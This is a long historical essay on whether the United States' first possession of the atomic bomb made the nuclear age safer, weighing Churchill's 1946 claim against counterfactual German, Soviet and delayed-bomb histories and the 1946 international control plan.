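# Whether American first possession of the atomic bomb made the nuclear age safer

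## What the claim says and what it must be compared with

The United States built the first atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Many people, at the time and since, have thought the world was fortunate that the United States got the bomb first.

Winston Churchill gave the best-known statement of their view in a speech on 5 March 1946 at a college in Fulton, Missouri. He had lost office the summer before and said he spoke only for himself, though President Truman had come a thousand miles to introduce him. The speech is more famous for the phrase "iron curtain". *What's the Context?* (2021), an article on the British government's history blog, notes that some people date the Cold War from the speech.

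In the published text, *Address given by Winston Churchill (Fulton, 5 March 1946)*, Churchill's remark about the bomb comes in a passage on the United Nations. He wanted the new organisation to have its own air squadrons, but he thought it "criminal madness" to let it have the secret of the bomb while the world was still so divided. He said that nobody in any country had slept less well because the knowledge and the raw materials were mostly in American hands. He did "not believe we should all have slept so soundly" if "some Communist or neo-Fascist State" had held the monopoly instead. He feared mainly that such a state could have used the mere dread of the bomb to force totalitarian rule on free countries. He claimed only that the West had a "breathing space", after which it would still, with effort, have enough superiority to deter others.

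The remark compares one country's monopoly on the atomic bomb with another's. A listener could agree with it and still think that everyone would have felt safer in 1946 if no country had the bomb.

### The weapons and the dates

The physics was then little more than seven years old. The American Physical Society's *December 1938* recounts that in that month the chemist Otto Hahn, in Berlin, had a result with uranium that he could not explain, and that Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. In some materials it also releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei and so start a chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016) explains that to make a bomb, engineers must bring together enough uranium-235 or plutonium-239, or compress it enough,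 to reach critical mass, the least amount that keeps the reaction going.

American scientists exploded the first atomic device, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Nobody knows how many people died. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, found that published figures cluster around two totals. The lower, about 110,000 for the two cities combined, comes from official American estimates of the 1940s. The higher, about 210,000, comes from Japanese and international scientists who recounted in the 1970s and added people the first counts had missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters. Wellerstein sees no reason to think the average of the two is more accurate. He also found that writers who stress the need for the bombings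 tend to use the lower total, while those who stress the victims' suffering tend to use the higher.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, in Kazakhstan. The historian Michael Gordin noted in a Carnegie Council talk on his book *Red Cloud at Dawn* that it was the ninth nuclear explosion in history and the first not set off by Americans. Americans had predicted that their monopoly would last anywhere from two years to forever. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, said 20 years, while the physicists who had worked for him tended to say about five. By 1949 the United States had about 200 weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute in Washington.

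Within six months of the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to heat and compress a second stage, in which light hydrogen nuclei fuse into heavier ones. The neutrons from that fusion then split a surrounding layer of uranium, which usually supplies more than half the total energy. This two-stage design has no theoretical size limit, whereas the size of an atomic bomb is limited in practice. The first full test, Ivy Mike, on 1 November 1952, had the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022). The Soviet Union exploded its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, according to Atomic Archive's *"Bravo" Both Triumphs and Fails*; accounts that give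 1953 refer to an earlier, weaker design.

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the official count by the NNSA, the agency that maintains them. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it passed 40,700. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world total in that year at about 70,300. Nine countries had about 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia made 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads built worldwide by 2013.

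### Deterrence

Bernard Brodie, a theorist at Yale, turned from studying sea power to nuclear strategy within days of Hiroshima. In 1946 he wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars, but "from now on" it must be "to avert them". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* credits him with the first cogent statement of nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation.

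Brodie also argued that deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. In passages that the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints, he warned that the bomb will encourage aggression if a state can use it without fear of substantial retaliation in kind. In 1946 only his own country, the United States, was in that position. The Soviet Union had a large army in Europe but could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence did not keep the United States from using the bomb again during its monopoly.

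A country deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written in 1958 for RAND, a research corporation that advised the US Air Force, challenged the belief that matching an enemy's weapons would deter him. Wohlstetter pointed out that one outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. Missile submarines, which the United States began to deploy in late 1960, are the standard example of a second-strike force because an attacker has trouble finding them.

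One school of scholars holds that once two rivals both have a second-strike capability, neither can gain by attacking or by building more weapons. They call this change the nuclear revolution. Francis Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) accepts their main point, that hardly any political aim is worth a thermonuclear war, but argues that American governments, contrary to the theory's predictions, kept looking for ways to regain superiority, and that Soviet leaders doubted their own second strike would stay secure. Robert Jervis, the school's leading thinker, conceded in 2018 that the second-strike forces of the 1980s may have been less secure than he had believed.

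### The "better us first" argument

Churchill left most of his reasoning unstated. Later defenders have filled it in, and the full argument for American first possession (being the first state with a usable atomic bomb) needs something like six premises:

1. The bomb was coming anyway. Once physicists had discovered fission, some government would build one before long, whatever the United States did.
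2. A worse power might have had it first.
3. The United States used its monopoly with restraint. After Nagasaki it dropped no more bombs, and it did not attack the Soviet Union while it could do so without nuclear reply.
4. The horror of Hiroshima discouraged later use.
5. Deterrence then proved stable.
6. The first builder was a careful custodian, which kept its weapons from exploding by accident or without orders.

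With the bomb replaced by advanced AI, much the same list now serves as a reason for careful developers to build that first.

Few defenders state all six, and some need fewer because they defend a narrower claim. In *The Moral Case for Dropping the Atomic Bombs* (*Skeptic*, 2026), Michael Shermer argues that the American project was clearly rational, since the best intelligence of the day indicated that the Nazis were working on a bomb. The project could have been rational even if the Germans were never close to succeeding, but that would not show that the world ended up safer.

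Not every premise gives a reason to prefer the United States in particular. According to the nuclear-revolution school, deterrence works in much the same way whatever a state's history, culture or type of regime. If the school is right, deterrence would have been about as stable had the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1945 and the United States in 1949, so its stability is no reason to be glad that Americans came first. The lesson of Hiroshima also came from the bombing itself, and might have been as vivid if another country had carried it out. That lesson is also hard to reconcile with praise of American restraint, because it required somebody to destroy a city. Which country came first matters most while only one state has the bomb, and afterwards through the habits of design and command that the first possessor sets.

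### What "safer" means

People who say that the nuclear age turned out safely usually mean that no nuclear war has happened since 1945. That outcome doesn't show that the age was safe, because a dangerous course can end well by luck, as when a drunk driver gets home unharmed.

A better measure is the expected toll from nuclear use. List the ways in which nuclear weapons might kill people in a given history, multiply the probability of each by the number of deaths it would cause, and add up the results:

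expected toll = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + p₃ × d₃ + …

Each p is the probability of one kind of event (a bomb on a city, an accident, an all-out war), and the d beside it is the number of people it would kill. One history is safer than another if its sum is lower. For the actual history, we count the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki with a probability of one and add the risk that the world ran after August 1945.

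Nuclear war can be less likely in one history than in another and still have a higher expected death toll. Suppose one history carries an even chance of a war in which a few atomic bombs kill 200,000 people, and another carries a one in a hundred chance of a thermonuclear war that kills 200 million. The expected toll is 100,000 in the first and 2 million in the second, which is twenty times higher even though nuclear war is fifty times less likely. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. The large arsenals that made leaders cautious also raised the number of people who would die if caution failed.

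The measure excludes the tyranny that Churchill feared, unless the tyrant used the bomb. It also excludes deaths in any conventional war that nuclear weapons may have prevented, which many defenders of deterrence consider the main thing to count. Both considerations are serious, and someone may well think them decisive, but they need their own evidence. Including them in the meaning of "safer" makes it hard to say what would count against the claim.

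### Safer than what

The claim is also incomplete without a stated alternative. People compare what happened with at least three imagined histories, and often switch between them without noticing.

In Churchill's comparison, **another state is first**, and Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union has the only atomic bombs for some years. American first possession looks best against this alternative, which deserves weight in proportion to its likelihood. If neither country could have had a bomb until well into the 1950s, an American decision not to build one in the 1940s would have delayed the bomb's arrival rather than led to a German or Soviet monopoly in 1945.

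If **the bomb had arrived a decade later**, around 1955, nobody would have bombed Hiroshima or Nagasaki, large stockpiles would have started to grow later, if at all, and governments would have had some years of peace in which to agree on controls. They might also have wasted those years. Several states might then have closed in on the bomb at the same time, in secret, without the example of a ruined city to make them cautious and with the hydrogen bomb perhaps only a few years behind (the Americans took seven years to get from Trinity to Ivy Mike). The Soviet bomb would probably have come later than 1949 too. Gordin notes that Hiroshima settled for Soviet scientists whether a bomb was possible, and that they learned a great deal from the official American history of the project, which appeared on 12 August 1945.

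In the remaining alternative, the United States still gets the bomb first, in 1945, but **nobody uses it on a city**. The United States might have demonstrated it over an empty place or held it back. This world begins with 110,000 to 210,000 fewer nuclear deaths, and without any lesson people may have learned from them. The two bombings can also be considered separately, so there are variants in which only one happens. Preble (2025), in *80 Years with the Bomb*, follows the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko in treating Hiroshima as the last act of the Second World War and Nagasaki as the first act of the Cold War. Defenders of the bombings reply that an invasion of Japan would have killed far more people, though those would not have been nuclear deaths. *Hiroshima, Nagasaki, and an Article of Faith*, a rejoinder to Shermer in *Skeptic*, also cautions against adding up those deaths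 too confidently. It accepts that reasoning about an invasion that never happened is legitimate, even necessary, but argues that projected deaths do not have the same standing as evidence as known deaths.

The claim can be true when compared with one of these worlds and false when compared with another. For illustration, the expected toll might be 5 million in the actual history, 20 million under a German monopoly, and 2 million with a ten-year delay. Churchill would then be right that people were better off than under a neo-Fascist monopoly, but they would have been better off still with no bomb until 1955. Someone who thinks the memory of Hiroshima prevented a thermonuclear war will rank the delayed world last. Both rankings are coherent, and someone can agree with Churchill without accepting either.

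### Why one kind of evidence will not do

Nobody can rerun 1945, and a war with hydrogen bombs, which dominates the expected toll, has never happened. Gavin regards this as the field's central difficulty. Social scientists look for patterns in what they can observe and historians reconstruct what took place, but neither has a thermonuclear war to study. He quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's dog that did not bark in the night. Gavin adds that scholars still cannot agree on the origins of the First World War, even though it did take place. Strong feelings add to the difficulty. Jervis said that in two of his best-known works he had been trying "to persuade as well as analyze".

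Each available kind of evidence covers only part of the argument. Archives can show how far German scientists had got during the war and what Truman's advisers told him, but not what Stalin would have done with a nuclear monopoly. A survey experiment can measure how people today react to the idea of a nuclear strike, which may differ from how a president in 1950 would have reacted if Hiroshima had never been bombed. Statistics of war can establish that the great powers have fought each other less since 1945, but they leave open how much of that is due to the bomb, let alone to which country had it first. The American accident files cover only American weapons, so anyone who calls the Americans the safer custodians has to estimate how safe bombs built in a hurry by Germany or the Soviet Union in 1945 would have been.

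## Who else could have built the bomb first

The "better us first" argument assumes that the bomb was coming anyway and that a worse power might have had it first. Testing these premises means asking what Germany, the Soviet Union or Britain would have done if the Americans had acted differently. Historians disagree about whether such counterfactuals are useful. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", while John Lewis Gaddis called them "the historian's virtual equivalent of laboratory experimentation". The political scientist Jack Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, quotes both men and thinks counterfactuals are useful if the historian follows some rules. Without rules, people tend to write "counterfactuals of convenience", which support what they already believed.

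### Rules for counterfactuals

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up the best-known set in 1996:

1. State exactly what changes and what should follow from it.
2. Make the assumptions that lead from the change to its result agree with one another and with the change itself. Philosophers call this cotenability.
3. Rewrite as little established history as possible.
4. Rely on theories that have good support.
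5. Rely on statistical patterns that have good support.
6. Use only generalisations that also hold in real cases, where somebody can check them.

Cotenability, the requirement that a counterfactual's assumptions be compatible with its premise, is easy to violate without noticing. Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that cars would have arrived sooner to replace them. Jon Elster objected that any country able to build cars early would also have been able to build railways.

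The minimal-rewrite rule favours changes that nearly happened. Levy gives the example of the 1914 plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which was more likely to fail than to succeed, so imagining that he survived requires changing very little history. By contrast, if leaders rejected an option because they thought their country lacked the resources for it, imagining that they chose it also requires removing the shortage. Levy adds that the chain of events should be short, since the chance of the final outcome is the product of the chances of all the steps, and that events may return to their original course by another route.

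The philosopher Virmajoki (2020) does not accept the minimal-rewrite rule. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, he argues that we can still learn what caused what by imagining a far-fetched change to history. He grants that such changes are harder to judge, because history offers few cases to compare them with. This is a serious difficulty when asking who might have had the bomb first.

### Germany's decision

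In 1939 Germany seemed the most likely country to build the bomb first. Hahn had found fission in Berlin, and within four months two Hamburg chemists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, had written to the German War Office that nuclear physics might lead to very powerful explosives. When war broke out, the Army took charge of uranium research and brought in Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, to work out the theory, as *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) recounts in its comparison of the first reactors in six countries. The work had low priority at first because, as the historian Mark Walker explains in his *Introduction* (2024) to a book on the German project, an army that was winning quickly did not need new weapons.

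By the end of 1941 Germany was no longer winning the war quickly. On 5 December, with German troops bogged down near Moscow, the Army's research chief, Erich Schumann, told the uranium institutes that he could justify their work only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". After a conference on 16 December, the Army heavily cut its funding for the work and passed control to a civilian research council.

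Haydn Belfield's 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* gives the Germans' reasons for not pursuing a bomb. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the raw materials and workers that a bomb would require. Heisenberg also could not promise that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Belfield dates Hitler's decision to June 1942, the month Heisenberg briefed Speer. But the Army had effectively made the decision the winter before, and *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, a biographical essay, treats the briefing as merely confirming it.

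The Germans turned down an enormous industrial programme. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the Manhattan Project, the American programme, employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Its spending that year was about 0.4 percent of American GDP. The whole programme cost $1.83 billion, two thirds of it for building plants. The United States could afford this, as it equalled about nine days of war spending. The historian David Holloway, in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, cites an estimate of about 1,000 people for the entire German project.

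Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, but the Germans never did. They did not try the most efficient arrangement of uranium in a reactor until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

After the war, some of the German physicists suggested another reason for their failure to build a bomb. The British had interned ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, and recorded their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker quotes Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker telling the others that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". If he was right, Germany came quite close to having a bomb, since the outcome depended on the consciences of a few physicists and others might have been willing to build one.

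But his colleague Otto Hahn said he did not believe it, and another colleague, Erich Bagge, called it absurd. Heisenberg said he had been glad, at heart, to end up working on a reactor, but he also said that in 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Even *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016), a former colleague's defence of Heisenberg, denies that moral scruples stopped the bomb. Gottstein thinks the project ended because a bomb would have been slow to build, expensive and useless for winning the war.

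### A world in which Hitler had the bomb

In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons to be of use in a reactor, perhaps because his sample was impure. His error left the Germans dependent on heavy water, and their main source was a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Correcting this measurement is the easiest change to make in an alternative history, and it might have given Germany a working reactor. Germany would still have lacked the factories, chemical works and bomb laboratory that the Americans built alongside their reactors.

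For Germany to build the bomb first, its Army would have had to decide the other way in December 1941. By Levy's rule that is a large change, because the Army turned the bomb down for lack of resources. The scenario also has a cotenability problem, meaning that the conditions it requires are hard to combine. Germany saw no need for the bomb while it was winning, and could not spare the workers once it stopped. The same problem applies to scientific talent. Ord credits part of the American success to Jewish scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe. Germany would have been stronger in physics if it had kept them, but it would probably have needed a very different regime to do so.

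If the Army had said yes anyway and German industry had matched the American pace, the first German bomb would have been ready around December 1944, since the Americans needed about three years from full commitment to a usable bomb. At the end of the war the Americans were making enough uranium-235 for one bomb every two months. At that rate Hitler would have had about three bombs before Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945. Germany would have had enough uranium. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the country at the end of the war, and each American uranium bomb took only about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. But these dates assume that separation plants on the American scale could have run undisturbed under Allied bombing, and Weizsäcker told the others at Farm Hall that the Americans would have destroyed them. If we count from June 1942 and use the Germans' own estimate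 of three to four years, the first bomb would have been ready after the surrender.

We can only guess what Hitler would have done with three bombs, but it is hard to think of a reason for him to hold them back. He was losing, and until the summer of 1945 nobody could have retaliated with atomic bombs. Brodie thought the bomb would encourage aggression when retaliation in kind was impossible. Hitler might have struck London or the Soviet armies, or threatened to, in the hope of a separate peace. If each bomb had killed as many people as the average of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, three would have killed between 165,000 and 315,000, a dreadful number but of the same order as the actual toll of the two bombs in Japan.

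The fear that drove the Manhattan Project was that Hitler would hold most of Europe for years and have the only atomic bombs. An American bomb would have been very valuable in that world, but it would have required a different outcome to the war as well as a more successful German uranium project. The Allied armies beat Germany without using an atomic bomb, ten weeks before the Trinity test. If the Americans had never started their project, Germany would very probably still have surrendered that spring with no bomb and no working reactor. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, judges that the chance of a German bomb was "always remote".

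### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union may seem the more plausible rival because it built a bomb four years after the Americans. It had very good physicists. In 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the same figure British scientists reached that year. The work stopped when Germany invaded.

Spies gave the Soviet Union information it could not have found out for itself. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet agent recruited at Cambridge, passed on the findings of the MAUD report, the British study that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible. The Soviet government had them about as early as the American scientists did, but it did not act on them. Holloway explains that the Germans were then approaching Moscow and that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered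 a small research project only in September 1942, and by 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. In May 1945 its leaders were asking for another 400 people. The Soviet Union also had very little uranium, and as late as August 1945 its officials did not know where they would find enough.

In 1943, Soviet scientists learned through espionage that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. They had thought that reactors needed enriched uranium, which they could not make. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, later gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. Ord reports the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

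Without the Manhattan Project, there would have been no American design to steal. Holloway believes that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without stolen information, only more slowly, but he adds that without an American bomb they would also have lacked "the challenge of Hiroshima", which led Stalin to make the project an emergency. Even with American designs and unlimited money, the Soviet crash programme took four years. Taking one to two years longer without those designs would have put the first test in 1950 or 1951, and that assumes Stalin had started just as urgently in August 1945, with no American bomb to alarm him. Walker finds it difficult to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the Manhattan Project and the two bombings.

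Stalin might eventually have built a bomb at his own pace. According to Holloway, he expected another great war in 20 or 30 years, and after 1945 he invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines. But he would have been first only if the United States and Britain had both held off well into the 1950s. Britain decided to build a bomb in the summer of 1941, before the Americans had committed themselves. The MAUD report greatly underestimated the cost, putting a plant that could make ten bombs a year at $20 million, when the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that. Britain would have been slow working alone, but it is hard to see why it would have been slower than a Soviet Union that had lost 26 or 27 million people and was not yet rushing to build a bomb.

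If Stalin had gained a monopoly anyway, Holloway's account suggests that he would have used it for pressure rather than for an attack. Stalin did not want a war in the late 1940s, though he was ready to raise tension, as he did when he blockaded Berlin. He assumed that the Americans would use their bomb to intimidate him, and it seems likely that he would have tried the same on them. This is an inference from how he behaved without the weapon, and having it might have made him bolder. Gaddis puts more weight on Stalin's character. Belfield cites Gaddis's 1997 history of the early Cold War on how Stalin's paranoia and distrust helped defeat proposals for international control. Such a ruler might have seen any American attempt to catch up as a threat and been tempted to prevent it. So Churchill had reason to prefer an American monopoly to a Soviet one. That does not show that the American project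 saved anyone from a Soviet monopoly, since its most likely effect was to bring the Soviet bomb forward.

### A bomb in the 1950s

If neither Germany nor the Soviet Union was about to build the bomb first, the most likely alternative to the American bomb of 1945 is a later bomb, probably still American or British. Belfield thinks the world might well have been safer if the bomb had come later.

His argument begins with Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and other refugee scientists, who pressed for an American bomb because they believed they were racing Hitler. They were wrong. Germany turned the project down, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war. Without the scientists' advocacy, the United States would probably not have made such a large effort to build the bomb, and after the war it would have found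 the expense harder to justify. He concludes that the effort mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, by "perhaps a decade". If they had arrived in the mid-1950s, it would have been after Stalin's death on 5 March 1953, and governments might have had a much better chance of agreeing on controls.

The first part of this argument holds up well. A slow committee ran the American project for three years on a budget of about $15 million, and the committee's head filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, had to fly from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. Walker agrees that without the threat of "Hitler's Bomb" there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945.

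The ten-year delay is less secure, because Belfield offers it as a plausible figure and does not derive it. Fear of Hitler was one motive for building a bomb, and fear of Stalin would soon have been another. The bomb would also have become cheaper. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got gas centrifuges to work after the war, and Ord estimates that the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods for separating uranium. All the great powers had begun research on reactors before they knew that reactors would produce plutonium, and they would presumably have continued it in peacetime. A delay of several years seems a fair assumption, but ten years would have required a good deal of self-restraint from several governments at once.

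Delaying the bomb until after Stalin's death would have removed only one of the obstacles to controlling it. Belfield himself blames the failure of the early proposals on American lack of interest as well as on Stalin. Holloway started his research in sympathy with the physicist Niels Bohr, who had wanted to approach Stalin about the bomb as a common danger, but Holloway came to doubt that either Stalin or Truman would have seen it that way. "Much better prospects" for control could therefore still be poor, because several things would all have had to happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the bomb comes after March 1953, a 50 percent chance that Stalin's successors and the Americans then negotiate in earnest, and a 40 percent chance that they reach an agreement that lasts. The chance of all three is 14 percent. Delay would have had some value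 even without a treaty, since there would have been fewer years in which large arsenals could go wrong.

The most serious objection is that nobody would have had the example of Hiroshima. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, suggested in July 1945 that using the bomb in war might show people how bad it was and so make nuclear peace more likely. Most of his colleagues feared instead that it would set a precedent. Without Hiroshima, the leaders of 1955 would have had only test films and casualty estimates to go on. If Teller was right, they might have learned how bad the bomb was in a war in which both sides had it.

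### Whether the decision was right

One reader replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight. Nobody in Washington had access to the German Army's files, and a murderous regime might have got the bomb first and kept its conquests permanently. Even a modest chance of that would have justified a large expense.

The evidence available at the time supported the same conclusion. Germans had discovered fission, an official conference in Berlin had urged a ban on uranium exports within months of the discovery, and German forces had captured the heavy-water plant in Norway. When Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, Bohr suspected that Heisenberg wanted to recruit him to work on a German bomb. Roosevelt approved the American programme on 9 October 1941, two months before the German Army gave up on its own programme. Reed points out that if the Allies had heard that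 the Germans were not building a bomb, they would probably have taken it for a trick.

Belfield does not really dispute this. He says the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they could know beforehand. That defends only the decision to start the project, as does Shermer's case for it. To show that the project made the world safer, defenders would have to show that the American bomb forestalled a German one, and there was no German bomb to forestall.

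The defence that the Allies did not know the state of the German programme also weakens as the war goes on. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money after September 1942, by which time the German Army had lost interest in a bomb, and more than half of it in 1944 alone. Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British, who feared a German bomb so much, seem to have done very little spying on the German programme until after D-Day. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb project to deter, and he resigned from the Manhattan Project. No other scientist left for that reason. By the following summer Germany had surrendered and there were other reasons to continue the project. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that the government had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and that Congress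 would want to know what it had got for the money.

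## What the United States did with its monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after Germany and Japan surrendered, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. Defenders of American first possession say that it behaved well in those years, and it did not use the bomb against anyone after Nagasaki. But this counts as restraint only if the United States could have gained something by acting, so the strength of their case depends on what it could have done with its monopoly.

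### The arsenal

For most of the period the United States had very few bombs. The political scientist Paul Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of his book *Tempting Fate*, reprints these estimates from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*:

| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
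| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The United States had 170 atomic bombs in 1949 by one count and about 200 by others. The 170 bombs together had about 40 percent of the explosive force of Ivy Mike, a single hydrogen device that the Americans tested in 1952.

The Americans could not have delivered even these bombs quickly. Civilian scientists had assembled every bomb exploded up to the summer of 1946, and many of them were going home. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, the Army formed its own assembly teams in New Mexico, which had to learn the work largely from manuals. In 1948 a crew of 39 still needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Together the teams could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing the year's whole stock would have taken almost a month.

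Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Late that year, General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force, Strategic Air Command, and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target, and half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet (nearly two miles), too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

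When Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", as a witness quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recalled. The armed forces thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union had a much larger army in Europe than the United States did. In 1948 the Americans had the equivalent of two divisions on occupation duty in Germany, while the Red Army had about 175 divisions in all. A policy paper that Truman approved that November stated that the Soviets could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American planners expected to retreat to Britain and the Suez area, bomb Soviet industry with atomic weapons for as long as necessary, and then raise a new army to retake the lost territory. Avey describes this as essentially a repeat of the Second World War with atomic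 bombs in place of conventional ones.

### How long the monopoly would last

How much the United States stood to lose by waiting depended on when the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science advisers, made the best early forecast. In 1945 they estimated three to four years, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study the Congressional Research Service prepared for the House of Representatives. Conant called General Groves's estimate of 20 years "highly unsafe".

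Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* found that Groves gave three different ranges in the autumn of 1945 for how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb: up to ten years in September, five to 20 in October, and 15 to 20 in November. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, which meant 1951. Arthur Compton, who had run the Chicago laboratory where the first reactor was built, said in 1948 that it would take at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the probable date at mid-1953. The Soviets tested a bomb eleven months later, nearly four years before the agency's probable date.

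The people with the most secret information often made the worst estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Groves knew that his own organisation controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he knew what it took to build the plants. He was right that uranium and industry would be the bottleneck, but he did not allow for Stalin's willingness to strip factories from occupied countries and starve the civilian economy to get round it. Nor does he seem to have accounted for the spies in his own project. Gordin also noticed that people who said "five years" in 1945 tended to say it again in 1947, which moved their predicted date from 1950 to 1952.

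These errors made it easier for the United States to wait, because a government that expects its monopoly to last until 1953 has little reason to act in 1948. The Americans discovered their mistake only after the monopoly had ended.

### The plan for international control

The Truman administration accepted that the monopoly would end, and it offered to give it up. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. The next month the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. To prepare for it, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee recruited five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was the only physicist among them. The consultants set out their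 plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

The consultants started from the fact that most of the steps toward a bomb are also steps toward a power station. If countries ran their own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine onwards and work out at each stage what it was for. That would take many experts, whom every host country would resent. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.

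The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than national governments, do the dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, build and run the plants that made bomb material, and alone do research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep safer activities, such as research reactors and some power reactors, under licence. The advantage was that nobody would have to prove bad intentions, because a government caught mining its own uranium would have broken the agreement whatever it said the uranium was for.

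The plan could not stop a government from seizing one of the Authority's plants. But the consultants estimated that the government would then need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat, giving other countries time to go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant. They relied partly on "denaturing", a way of contaminating nuclear fuel so that it could run a reactor but not readily be used in a bomb. Wu points out that 25 years later nobody had shown that this worked in practice.

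Under the plan, the United States would share its atomic knowledge in stages. It would first tell the UN commission enough to judge the plan. Acheson's committee thought this disclosure might cut up to a year from the five that a well-equipped country would need to build a bomb. Most of the remaining science would follow once the Authority existed, then the industrial methods, and finally the design of the bomb. The committee expressly left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

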